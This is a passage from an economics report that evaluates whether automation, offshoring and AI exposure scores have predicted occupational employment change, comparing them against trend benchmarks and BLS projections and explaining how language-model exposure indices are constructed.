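The smaller figure better describes the difference an observer would see between two ordinary occupations. The estimates imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two scores, so an occupation with mean exposure one standard deviation higher usually also has concentration about 0.8 standard deviations higher. The net effect is −13.2 + 0.8 × 6.5, or about −8 points.

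Patterson questioned what the positive effect of concentration means. It may show that workers moved to other tasks within the same job, as the researchers' model assumes. But exposure could also look concentrated mainly when machines affect minor tasks, in which case an occupation would keep its workers because its core task survived, even if nobody changed how they spent their time. The difference matters for forecasts because an occupation can survive the automation of its central task under the first explanation, but probably not under the second. Task weights could help distinguish the two, but Papanikolaou and Schmidt doubt that current language models can supply reliable ones.

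Another problem is that employment trends may influence which jobs inventors target. If inventors try to replace workers who are becoming scarce, the scarcity could cause both the patents and the fall in employment. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a substitute for the exposure score that should be unaffected by conditions in the occupation. They predicted the number of patents in each technology field from breakthroughs in other fields 5 to 20 years earlier. For instance, breakthroughs in information storage predicted the growth of computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s.

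The ten-year effect of mean exposure with the instrument is −13.5, almost the same as before. This counts against the idea that labor scarcity explains the result, but a similar result was likely because the instrument tracks the original score very closely. The instrument also uses the same task lists and census codes, so it does not correct for hindsight or misclassified workers.

Whether an occupation is manual explains more of the effect. Manual tasks have been more exposed to new technology than other tasks throughout the period, and manual occupations have shrunk for many reasons. When the researchers controlled for the shares of manual and cognitive tasks in each occupation, the ten-year effect of mean exposure shrank by about half, to −7.1, and the twenty-year effect shrank from −21 to −5.6, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers describe the reduction as modest,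 but someone who knew only which occupations were manual could have made a good part of the same forecast.

### Results that changed over time

The link between exposure and employment is weak in the early censuses. The researchers repeated the test with tasks from two other language models, GPT-4o without web search and Meta's Llama. The table gives the ten-year effect of mean exposure at equal concentration.

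| Period | GPT-4o with search | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1920 | −8.8 | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| 1910–1970 | −15.4 | −14.7 | −7.2 |
| 1960–2020 | −15.0 | −14.6 | −13.8 |

For 1850–1920, only the first of the three estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and even that model shows no clear effect over twenty years. The results are weak mainly in 1880–1920. One explanation is the poor match between old and new occupation codes. The researchers also suggest that technology may have helped workers more in those years, that railroads expanded the market for manufactured goods, and that immigration changed the supply of factory labor.

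The three models agree closely on the recent period and hardly at all on the earliest one, so poor task lists are probably part of the problem. The early results are better treated as uninformative than as evidence that exposure had no effect. The researchers based the rest of their analysis on the years since 1910, when the census classification improved. They had sound reasons, but they chose this period after seeing that the earlier results were weak.

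The effects also depend on the kind of task. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the task entries, and it classed 45 percent as manual, 34 percent as cognitive and 21 percent as interpersonal. Occupations whose manual tasks had more exposure lost employment in both 1910–1970 and 1960–2020. More exposure in cognitive tasks was associated with employment gains in 1910–1970 but losses in 1960–2020.

The researchers explain the reversal by arguing that earlier inventions made cognitive work more productive, whereas computers could do some of it, probably the routine part. Whatever its cause, the reversal shows a problem for forecasting. An analyst in the 1960s who relied on the previous half-century would have expected occupations with exposed cognitive tasks to keep gaining workers, and would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect.

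Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear relationship with employment in either period. Patents related to these tasks made up almost none of the total in the nineteenth century and only about 5 percent by 2010, according to *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, an NBER summary of the research. With so little exposure to study, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether interpersonal work is safe from automation.

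### Older and younger workers

An occupation could shrink without forcing out its existing workers if young people stopped entering it. To see whether this happened, the researchers followed age groups from one census to the next. For example, they compared the number of people aged 26 to 45 in an occupation with the number aged 36 to 55 ten years later. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure, ignoring concentration.

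| Group | Over ten years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| New entrants, aged 16–25 at the end | −9.1 | −18.4 |
| Aged 16–25 at the start | −2.4 | −8.8 |
| Aged 26–45 at the start | −6.7 | −15.4 |
| Aged 46–65 at the start | −11.4 | −34.7 |

Fewer young people entered exposed occupations, but the largest losses were among older people who already worked in them. The researchers think this is because older workers' skills are more often tied to the technology being replaced. When they adjusted for concentration, the differences between age groups over ten years mostly disappeared, but the oldest group still lost far more over twenty years.

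The twenty-year estimate for the oldest group mainly reflects how many people were still working past the usual retirement age, because the group was 66 to 85 by the end of the period and the count excludes anyone over 75. Census counts can't show what became of the people who left an occupation.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* by following individual workers' earnings in Social Security records. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with earnings about 2 percent lower over the next five years. Older workers lost more than younger ones, and the best-paid workers in an occupation lost more than twice the average. Three of the four researchers also worked on the later census study, so the support comes from different data but not from an independent team.

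Kerr cites Swedish research with a somewhat different result. Between 1986 and 2013, workers who started in occupations that later shrank by at least a quarter earned about 5 percent less than similar workers in other occupations. Those who started at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost about 10 percent. The Swedish study covers occupations that declined for any reason, which may be why the lowest-paid workers did worst there, while the highest-paid did worst in the research on technology exposure.

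### How well the score predicts growth

An occupation's employment growth over a decade has a standard deviation of about 75 percent, so an effect of 13 points is easily lost among everything else that happens to it. To see how easily, take two occupations with equal concentration that are one standard deviation apart in mean exposure. Assume that the other influences on their growth are independent and follow a normal distribution. The difference between their growth rates then has a standard deviation of 75 × √2, or about 106 points, and

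13.2 ÷ 106 ≈ 0.12

The more exposed of two occupations would grow more slowly about 55 percent of the time, if the difference in their growth is normally distributed with an average 0.12 standard deviations from zero in the expected direction. Most pairs of occupations also differ in concentration, and for them the effect of about 8 points lowers the share to 53 percent.

The score predicts better when two occupations differ widely in exposure. If two occupations have the same concentration, but one is two standard deviations above average in mean exposure and the other is two below, the more exposed one would grow more slowly in about 69 percent of cases. This assumes that the effect stays proportional over such a wide range, and few pairs of occupations are that far apart.

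The two exposure scores also explain little of the variation in growth within each decade. The share explained, or R², is about 0.02 with the scores alone. It rises to 0.05 over ten years and 0.07 over twenty when the researchers add the occupation's initial size and past growth, but most of that increase has nothing to do with exposure.

The score's predictive validity depends on how much it adds to the trend benchmark. The published tables do not give the fit of past growth by itself, but the size of the coefficients suggests that exposure contributes only about 0.01 of the 0.05. Its value on the skill measure, where a perfect forecast gets 1, would therefore be about 0.01. Even this overstates its predictive skill, because the researchers fitted the equation to the same outcomes that it predicts.

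Some of the variation is measurement error, which no score could predict. If true growth rates were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 75 log points, about a third of occupations would more than double or more than halve in a typical decade, relative to the average. Reclassification and small samples must account for some of that. The 1950 figures come from a 1 percent sample, in which an occupation with 2,000 workers appears as about 20 records. Chance alone would often change its estimated size by a fifth.

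Better data would probably not improve the score's results much. If half the variance in growth were measurement error, the 55 percent would rise only to 57 percent. When the researchers repeated the test with more weight on large occupations, whose counts are more reliable, R² rose only from 0.019 to 0.025.

The fit is noticeably better for recent decades. For 1960–2020, R² is 0.058 over ten years and 0.093 over twenty, but these figures include the effect of an occupation's initial size. With an R² of 0.058, a forecaster comparing two occupations whose predicted growth differs by one standard deviation would correctly identify the faster-growing one about 57 percent of the time.

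### Why the score explains groups better than occupations

The same research also found that technology accounted for 35 to 50 percent of the gaps in employment growth between broad groups of occupations from 1910 to 2020. The table gives these gaps in percentage points a year. "Manual" means production, construction and transportation work.

| Groups compared | Actual gap | Predicted gap | Share explained |
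|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least educated fifths | 3.1 | 1.1 | 35% |
| Low-skill services and manual | 1.7 | 0.8 | 50% |
| High-skill and manual | 2.1 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Most and least female fifths | 1.6 | 0.8 | 48% |

Both results can be true because errors for individual occupations tend to cancel out in a group. In a group of 50 occupations, the random part of average growth is about one-seventh as large as it is for a single occupation. Under the earlier assumptions, if two such groups were one standard deviation apart in average exposure, the more exposed group would grow more slowly about 81 percent of the time. A score can therefore help a country plan its training budget even if it is nearly useless to someone choosing between two careers.

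The group results also benefit from hindsight, because the researchers estimated the effect of exposure separately for each starting decade, using the same employment changes they wanted to explain. A forecaster in 1910 could not have known, for example, that the effects would be especially large for 1910–1940.

The predictions also include growth in the number of patents relevant to each industry, which was associated with higher employment across that industry. Patterson pointed out that this measure mixes very different inventions. In the telephone industry, it would cover better cables and more attractive desk sets, which brought in customers, as well as the automatic exchange. It also raises the prediction for every occupation in an industry equally, so operators are credited with growth that mainly helped technicians. Papanikolaou accepted that the team's framework misses such differences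 and said they were working on one that allows for them.

"Share explained" can also mislead. For 1980–2020, the predicted gap between the most and least female occupations was 1.2 points a year and the actual gap was 0.8, which makes the share explained 145 percent. Other forces must have worked against the predicted change, and they could also have worked in its favor in the cases where the prediction looks accurate.

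### How close the test comes to a forecast

The researchers compared patents with employment changes over the same years. An occupation's score for 1950–1960 depends on patents issued up to the end of that decade, so nobody could have calculated it in 1950. This timing is reasonable for measuring the effects of technology, which was their aim, but the test does not show how well a score fixed in advance would have predicted employment changes.

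The instrument uses earlier breakthroughs and the previous decade's links between patents and tasks, and it gives a similar result. This suggests, indirectly, that much of the useful information was available beforehand. But the researchers identified breakthroughs partly by their influence on later patents, which people at the time could not have seen.

Kogan and colleagues came closer to a real forecast. They averaged each occupation's exposure to breakthrough patents over the preceding ten years and compared it with employment over the next ten, starting in 1910. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with employment growth 0.55 to 0.64 percentage points a year slower. This adds up to about 6 points over a decade, close to the later study's estimate without adjusting for concentration. After twenty years, the shortfall was 15 to 17 percent.

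This version also relies on hindsight. It chooses breakthroughs the same way, and it takes its task descriptions for every decade from the 1991 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. A job that machines changed between 1910 and 1991 would therefore have the wrong tasks for 1910.

Kogan and colleagues also tested whether better analysis of the same kind of text would predict much more. They extracted 500 topics from patents issued since 1976, kept those associated with falling employment, and combined them into a new predictor. Although they had chosen the topics for this association, the new predictor did only about as well as the original exposure score. They see this performance as a likely upper limit for forecasts based on patents and job descriptions. A more flexible method might exceed it, but the result gives little reason to expect that better text matching alone would turn exposure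 scores into good forecasts.

Patents are a poor guide to when a technology will change work. John Haltiwanger, another economist at the Brookings discussion, gave the example of the barcode, which was patented in 1952 but took several decades to transform retail work. Papanikolaou agreed that patents don't show how long a technology takes to spread, but said alternatives such as company reports are also imprecise.

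The researchers partly allowed for delay by measuring employment over longer periods. The effect of a decade's exposure kept growing for about 50 years, then levelled off. However, mean exposure in one decade has a correlation of 0.90 with mean exposure in the next, so some of the later losses may be due to later inventions. The high correlation also means that much the same occupations score highly decade after decade, so the score contains little information about when any of them will start to shrink.

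All these estimates are relative. The effect for each decade absorbs any change common to all occupations, so the estimated effect of exposure would have been the same if a technology had cut employment by a fifth in every occupation. The economist Adrien Auclert suggested adding assumptions about how many people want to work at a given wage, which would allow an estimate of total employment. Papanikolaou replied that the data offered little basis for choosing those assumptions. The researchers' projection for AI has the same limit, so it covers how jobs will shift between occupations but not how many jobs there will be.

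## How earlier forecasts of job loss turned out

Schmidt and colleagues built their scores after the employment changes had happened. Forecasts published in advance avoid this hindsight, and several are now old enough to check against actual employment. Occupations rated as more at risk by the best-known automation scores did grow more slowly, but the scores added almost no predictive power beyond simpler predictors. A well-known set of offshoring scores had no relationship with job growth.

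### Grading a forecast made in advance

Grading a forecast requires a copy of its scores, occupation codes and cut-offs exactly as published. The website described in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* updates its forecasts in real time, so anyone grading them has to save a dated copy.

Before looking at the results, whoever grades a forecast has to choose an end date and an outcome, such as the percentage change in the number of workers between 2013 and 2023. They also have to decide how to handle occupation codes that split or merge during that period.

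The next step is to compare ranks by checking whether occupations with higher scores grew more slowly. Comparing the sizes of the changes is harder because it requires a rule for turning scores into growth rates, which few forecasters supply. The forecast then has to be more accurate than the trend benchmark.

The numbers in this example are invented. The forecaster has announced that percentage growth over the next decade will be 25 − 50 × score.

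| Occupation | Score | Growth, last decade | Forecast from score | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typists | 0.85 | −20 | −17.5 | −16 |
| File clerks | 0.80 | −10 | −15 | −12 |
| Cashiers | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Cooks | 0.20 | +10 | +15 | +8 |
| Nurses | 0.15 | +20 | +17.5 | +24 |

The score and last decade's growth trend both rank all five occupations correctly, but the trend predicts the size of the changes more accurately. The mean squared error is 23.7 for the score and 11.2 for the trend, so the score's skill is 1 − 23.7 ÷ 11.2, or about −1.1.

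Combining the trend with the scores doesn't help either. The trend was 4 points too low both for typists, who had the highest score, and for nurses, who had the lowest. The scores therefore can't be used to tell which way to correct the trend, and in a regression on both predictors, the score has a weight of exactly zero.

Real scores can easily have this problem, because occupations suited to automation have often been losing work to machines for years before anyone scores them.

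### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne's forecast began with 70 occupations, which they labeled with a group of machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop in early 2013. According to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), the group asked whether "state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment" could do each job, given plenty of data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, sometimes in simplified form, and a 0 otherwise.

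They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including accountants, loan officers, cashiers, taxi drivers and dishwashers. Nurses, lawyers, judges and economists were among the 33 that got a 0.

Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict a label from other information. They gave it nine O*NET ratings for each occupation, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, which they thought captured the main obstacles to automation. The classifier estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was at least 0.7, and those occupations accounted for 47 percent of US jobs in 2010.

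The probability estimates whether an occupation resembles the ones the Oxford group labeled as automatable. It is easy to misread as the chance that a worker will lose a job by a certain year.

The estimated share of jobs at high risk also depends heavily on the cut-off. Using BLS counts of employees, Coelli and Borland found that 48 percent of jobs had an automation probability above 0.7, 64 percent above 0.5, and 31 percent above 0.9.

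Frey and Osborne gave no firm date for their forecast, referring to "some unspecified number of years" and elsewhere to "perhaps a decade or two". They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with a first wave of automation, a slowdown, and then a second wave. The slowdown corresponds to a gap in the middle of the probability scale, where few occupations fall. Coelli and Borland think this gap is much more likely to be a by-product of the statistical method, which tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1.

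They also doubt the Oxford group's labels. O*NET's tasks for accountants and auditors include interviewing workers and conferring with company officials, which seems well beyond the equipment of 2013. They also object that AI was unlikely to take over the interpretation of accounts. That objection looks weaker now, but the Oxford group was supposed to judge the technology of its own time.

Frey and Osborne named dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their model tended to give higher probabilities of automation to occupations that needed more manual dexterity. Coelli and Borland attribute this mainly to the training labels, because they found much the same problem with simpler classifiers.

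### Why another estimate was only 9 percent

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that people in the same occupation do different work. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half the week talking to clients. They therefore used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each worker. In 2017 they concluded that only 9 percent of US jobs were at risk.

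Coelli and Borland found an explanation for this result in the survey data, which sort workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and miss much of the difference between the occupations within each group. Blending risky and safe occupations pulls the estimates towards the middle, so fewer workers end up above a high cut-off. Many readers had taken the result as evidence that differences between workers protect most jobs.

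The 9 percent figure is also not fully independent of Frey and Osborne's estimate. Arntz and her colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so both estimates depend on the same 70 labels.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Bessen pointed out that none of the 37 occupations had been fully automated by 2016. He concluded that either the labels were wrong or substantial economic or technical obstacles prevented the jobs from being automated. Either explanation would make the labels a poor forecast, but under the second they could still be right about what machines could do.

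Three years was a short time for an occupation to disappear, so growth rates are more informative. Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent and the others by 10.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the full range of probabilities instead of two groups, they found a clearer relationship. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points more slowly than one with a probability of 0, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

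An older, simpler classification accounted for most of that link. It sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. These broad types alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation in growth, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised the figure to 8.4 percent. The small increase is unsurprising because the Oxford group had labeled 19 of the 20 routine occupations on its list as automatable.

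Forecasts for individual occupations could be far off. Personal care aides had a high risk score, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in the five years.

This test did not include the trend benchmark, and five years covered only part of "a decade or two". It was also lenient, because Coelli and Borland asked only whether the probabilities helped to explain which occupations grew faster, not whether the predicted losses had occurred.

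In the OECD study *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez examined a larger group of 21 countries using related risk estimates. Employment had grown since 2012 by about 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. The estimates ranked the two groups correctly on average, but the high-risk group still gained jobs. Without a comparison with earlier growth, the gap does not show that the risk estimates predicted anything that past trends would not have.

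### How unusual the predicted losses would be

In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the economist Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that prominent writers had cited as threatened by robots and AI. He classed ten of them, such as truck drivers, janitors and interpreters, as probably little affected by earlier computers. Employment in those ten grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as total employment. Employment in the other 17, which included cashiers, telemarketers and journalists, grew by 2.7 percent.

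Handel's result is a fair check on the examples, though not all the writers had set dates for their predictions. In a forecast with clearer dates, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave a bleak outlook in 2016 for radiologists' jobs over the next five to ten years. The number of radiologists whose main work was patient care rose by 1.6 percent over the next three years, to 37,068, while their share of all physicians fell from 4.35 to 4.26 percent. Anyone grading such a forecast could report a rise or a fall, so the measure has to be chosen beforehand.

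Handel also found that only 15 percent of occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade between 1999 and 2018, and these had held 9 percent of jobs in 1999. Occupations that shrank by more than 45 percent over the whole period lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999.

He compares these losses with a 47 percent fall in total employment over 20 years. Frey and Osborne's figure was the share of jobs at high risk, and other jobs could have grown in the meantime. But many people understood it as a forecast of such a fall, and the comparison is useful for judging that reading.

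Handel's data also give the Oxford labels some support. Eight of the 37 "automatable" occupations, including data entry keyers, file clerks and switchboard operators, were among the 30 that lost the most jobs from 1999 to 2018. However, 14 of those 19 years came before the labels, so anyone using recent employment figures in 2013 would probably have chosen many of the same occupations.

### Jobs that could move abroad

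Forecasts of offshoring, the movement of work to other countries, raise the same questions as forecasts of automation. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) scored 817 occupations by how easily companies could move the work abroad. Data entry keyers and computer programmers got the maximum score of 100, while lawyers and farmers were among those Blinder considered impossible to move. He estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs could be offshored, either already or within a decade or two.

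Blinder relied on his own judgment because job descriptions gave misleading results. For example, O*NET rated communication with outsiders as important for editors and telemarketers, which might suggest that employers need them nearby, but a person would know that telemarketers work by telephone. He acknowledged that subjective scores are hard to replicate and can be biased towards what the scorer already believes. This matters less when testing the forecasts, since anyone can check a published score against later events, however the scorer arrived at it.

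In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) compared the scores with job growth in 414 occupations over roughly the following decade. He found no statistically significant relationship, whether or not he gave larger occupations more weight. A small effect is still possible, because with 414 occupations a correlation weaker than about 0.1 would usually not be statistically significant.

Blinder's scores did predict where remote work would grow, as the share of people working from home had risen most in the occupations he thought easiest to move abroad. He had identified work that people could do at a distance, but employers often gave it to Americans working from home. Ozimek's report relies partly on data from Upwork, which runs a website for hiring remote freelancers and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the main comparisons use Census Bureau data.

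The AI company Anthropic cites this episode as a reason for humility about forecasts and says that most of the vulnerable jobs "maintained healthy employment growth" a decade later. Ozimek's published result is slightly different. The most offshorable occupations grew no faster or slower than the least offshorable ones.

The average also obscures at least one forecast that seems to have been right. The number of computer programmers fell by 41 percent between 2008 and 2018, and according to Handel, BLS expected a further decline mostly because of offshoring. The number of applications software engineers rose by 83 percent over the same decade, so some of the decline may reflect a change of job title.

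### The record of government projections

BLS has published outlooks for individual occupations for about 80 years, which makes them the best long record of employment forecasts. Many of the older outlooks are written in words rather than numbers. In 1963, for instance, BLS expected supersonic airliners to slow the growth of airline jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) describes how the economist Maxim Massenkoff used a language model to turn the outlooks into numbers. Occupations with strong outlooks grew significantly faster, but the predictions were not much better than a forecast based only on the previous decade's growth.

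*Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of The Indicator from Planet Money featuring Massenkoff, gives a more favorable impression of BLS forecasts. The forecasts were right about whether an occupation would grow or shrink roughly 70 percent of the time. The third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57 percent over two decades, compared with 12 percent for the bottom third.

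Most occupations grow, which makes a 70 percent success rate less impressive. In Handel's data for 1999–2018, about 58 percent of occupations grew or held steady, so predicting growth for every occupation would have been right more often than not. BLS expects total employment to grow by only 3.1 percent between 2024 and 2034, according to *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). With growth that slow, employment in more occupations may barely change, which would make the direction hard to predict.

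The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also evaluates its own forecasts. In *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), it checked the growth categories it had printed in its career handbook. One of its worst errors was for secretaries outside law and medicine. BLS had expected them to gain 385,000 jobs by 2000, but they lost 59,000. Office technology made secretaries more productive, and managers began to do more of their own routine office work.

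A good exposure score might have helped here. If secretaries had been gaining jobs before 1988, a forecast based on the trend would also have missed the decline, but a list of tasks that word processors could do might have pointed to it. A score has the best chance of beating the trend at turning points like this.

Handel's tables can be used to compare BLS projections with the trend for a more recent decade. The table shows percentage employment growth for six of his occupations.

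| Occupation | Actual, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30.4 | −2.9 | −41.3 |
| Telemarketers | −36.6 | −11.1 | −50.9 |
| Ticket agents | −35.9 | +8.1 | −20.5 |
| Loan officers | +49.0 | +10.1 | −3.5 |
| Personal financial advisors | +86.9 | +30.1 | +30.4 |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3 | +22.2 | +49.4 |

BLS expected these occupations' growth rates to move much closer to the average. This assumption worked well for occupations that had been booming but poorly for those already in steep decline.

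Handel's tables have comparable figures for 24 of the 27 occupations. The BLS projection was closer to the outcome for 13 of them, and the trend was closer for 11. The typical error was about 13 points for BLS and 12 for the trend.

BLS gets a high skill score of 0.68 on these occupations, but only 0.07 when interpreters and translators are excluded. Their number had roughly tripled from a low base, and the trend forecast missed badly by predicting that it would triple again. Squared errors give great weight to a single large error, so a grader should also report the typical error and check whether one small occupation determines the result.

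The comparison is rough because the earlier growth rates leave out the self-employed and run a year past the start of the projection, and because people worried about automation chose the occupations. Even so, the result fits Massenkoff's finding that BLS projections are only slightly more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

### Carrying results from robots and software over to AI

Michael Webb tried to give AI exposure scores a historical basis in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020). He measured how much the wording of patents overlapped with the wording of job descriptions by matching pairs of verbs and nouns. For example, a patent for a system to "diagnose disease" would match a doctor's task. He did this separately for robots, software and AI.

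In earlier decades, employment and wages fell in occupations highly exposed to robots or software. Webb used the size of those declines to estimate what AI would do. Since AI patents tended to match the tasks of highly skilled workers, he predicted that AI would narrow the wage gap between high and low earners.

The check against past employment supports the method for robots and software, but it does not test the AI forecast. Webb's prediction assumes that a given amount of overlap with AI patents will reduce employment by as much as the same overlap with robot or software patents did. That holds only if AI is similar to those technologies in how much it replaces labor rather than assisting it, how customers respond to lower prices, and how quickly firms adopt it.

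The reversal Schmidt and colleagues found for cognitive tasks gives some reason for doubt. Researchers can still grade Webb's AI scores as a forecast, because he published them before chatbots spread.

### Whether technical potential counts as a forecast

Researchers who build exposure scores often reply that they measured technical potential and never predicted job losses. Blinder has a strong case for this defense, because he wrote that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move abroad, warned readers not to treat his scores as probabilities, and expected far fewer jobs to move than could. Ozimek found that the scores did not predict job growth, which leaves open whether Blinder was right about which work could move.

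Frey and Osborne have a weaker case for saying they made no forecast. They wrote that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but also that occupations with high probabilities of automation "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". The second statement is a prediction about what employers will do, even without an exact date.

The defense also applies only when a score is tested against employment. The score can still be tested against capability, and for most of the 37 occupations, passing that test would have required showing that the equipment of 2013 could do every task in the job. The defense doesn't help anyone who uses a score to plan a career or a retraining program, either.

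The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly calls its figures "a projection and not a forecast" because they describe long-term growth under neutral assumptions and leave out recessions. It has still compared them with actual employment and published the errors, including the one of 444,000 jobs for secretaries.

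## How language-model exposure scores are built, and how far they agree

The best-known exposure scores for language models rank occupations similarly, with office and analytical jobs near the top and physical jobs near the bottom. Estimates of how many workers are exposed differ far more, because they depend on choices that no data can settle. Scores from 2023 also match fairly well with the occupations whose workers reported using AI in 2025 and 2026, but these findings don't show whether the scores can forecast employment.

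### Rating tasks one by one

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues scored the 19,265 tasks in O*NET, and many later measures reuse their ratings or rubric. The raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. A task has direct exposure (E1) if ChatGPT alone could save that much time. It has exposure with added software (E2) if ChatGPT alone could not, but a program built on a language model could. All other tasks have no exposure (E0).

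An occupation's score is then

share of tasks rated E1 + δ × share of tasks rated E2

where δ is the credit for exposure that depends on added software. It is 0 in the version called alpha, 0.5 in beta and 1 in gamma, which the 2023 paper calls zeta. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

Suppose a bookkeeping clerk had only these five tasks, with invented ratings.

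| Task | Type | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to customers about unpaid bills | Core | E1 | 2/9 |
| Match invoices with order forms | Core | E2 | 2/9 |
| Reconcile bank statements | Core | E2 | 2/9 |
| Take cash to the bank | Core | E0 | 2/9 |
| Summarize the month's accounts | Supplemental | E1 | 1/9 |

The E1 tasks have a combined weight of 3/9 and the E2 tasks 4/9, so

alpha = 3/9 = 0.33

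beta = 3/9 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 0.56

gamma = 3/9 + 4/9 = 0.78

An analyst who counts every occupation above 0.5 as exposed would include this clerk under beta but not under alpha. The same choice greatly changes national totals. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that language models could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8 percent of jobs on their own, and in just over 46 percent with added software.

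Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed language-model output for OpenAI, so they knew the technology better than they knew most of the occupations.

On direct exposure (E1), the human raters and GPT-4 gave the same answer for 81 percent of tasks, but their answers had a correlation of just 0.22. Each gave an E1 to about 15 percent of tasks, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance. These figures imply that GPT-4 also gave an E1 to about a third of the tasks that the human raters did. The correlation rises to 0.65 when E1 and E2 count equally. It was apparently easier to agree on whether language models could ever speed up a task than on whether ChatGPT already could.

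### Scoring abilities instead of tasks

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built their index from the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. They asked people on a crowdwork website how closely each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition and language modeling, related to each ability. They used the answers to rate each ability's exposure.

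According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they then averaged the ratings for each occupation, with more weight on abilities that are important and prevalent in the job:

occupation score = Σ (exposure × importance × prevalence) ÷ Σ (importance × prevalence)

A job that used only written comprehension (exposure 0.8, combined weight 3) and manual dexterity (exposure 0.2, combined weight 1) would score (2.4 + 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.65. The last step rescales the scores of all 774 occupations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A final score of 1 therefore means that an occupation is one standard deviation more exposed than average, not that AI could do all of its work.

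The index uses data from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so it is a forecast of anything language models have done since. Its drawback is that it measures the abilities a job requires, not the tasks it involves. It can show that bookkeepers read a lot, but not which of their tasks a machine might take over.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

Anthropic published an exposure measure in March 2026 that starts from records of how people use its Claude models. It covers work-related conversations and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically.

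A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in these records and has a beta rating of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues. A task that meets both conditions scores between 0.5 and 1, with full weight given to use in which Claude does the task on its own and half weight to use in which it assists a person. Anthropic then averages the task scores for each occupation, weighting each task by Claude's estimate of the time workers spend on it.

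Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent, and about 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, the theoretical measure is 94 percent, but observed exposure is only 33 percent.

Anthropic interprets this gap as room for use to grow, which is plausible but not the only explanation. Lawyers may use a specialist legal product that Anthropic's records don't cover, and some tasks may face legal barriers. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for this task.

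Anthropic's measure of use gives assisted use half the weight of automated use. That ratio is also a guess about how much each affects employment, and Anthropic chose it without fitting it to any record of job losses.

### What the BLS categories combine

BLS's August 2026 categories draw on five sources. Three are theoretical: the Felten index, the Eloundou scores, and a score by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had an older OpenAI model apply the Eloundou rubric. The other two are Anthropic's measure and one from Microsoft, which matches conversations with its Copilot assistant to work activities and takes into account how often the AI succeeded.

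BLS converted each source's scores to percentile ranks, so that an occupation at 0.80 scores higher than 80 percent of the others. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks. It then used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations by these two medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS estimated at least one missing rank for 75 occupations.

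Three of the five sources depend on the Eloundou rubric or ratings, so the five are less independent than they look. Suppose an occupation ranks at 0.90 in the Eloundou scores, 0.85 in the Eisfeldt scores and 0.40 in the Felten index. The median is 0.85, and it would be the same if the Felten rank were 0.10.

BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, and do not separate work that AI would take over from work that it would assist. A low category does not mean that an occupation is safe. The categories are also purely relative, so they would not change if AI advanced equally in every occupation.

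### How closely the scores agree

Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, found a correlation of 0.83 and a rank correlation of 0.85 between beta and the Felten index across 780 occupations. The agreement is close for two methods with so little in common, but Yu cautions that they are not fully independent, since both use O*NET's descriptions of the same jobs.

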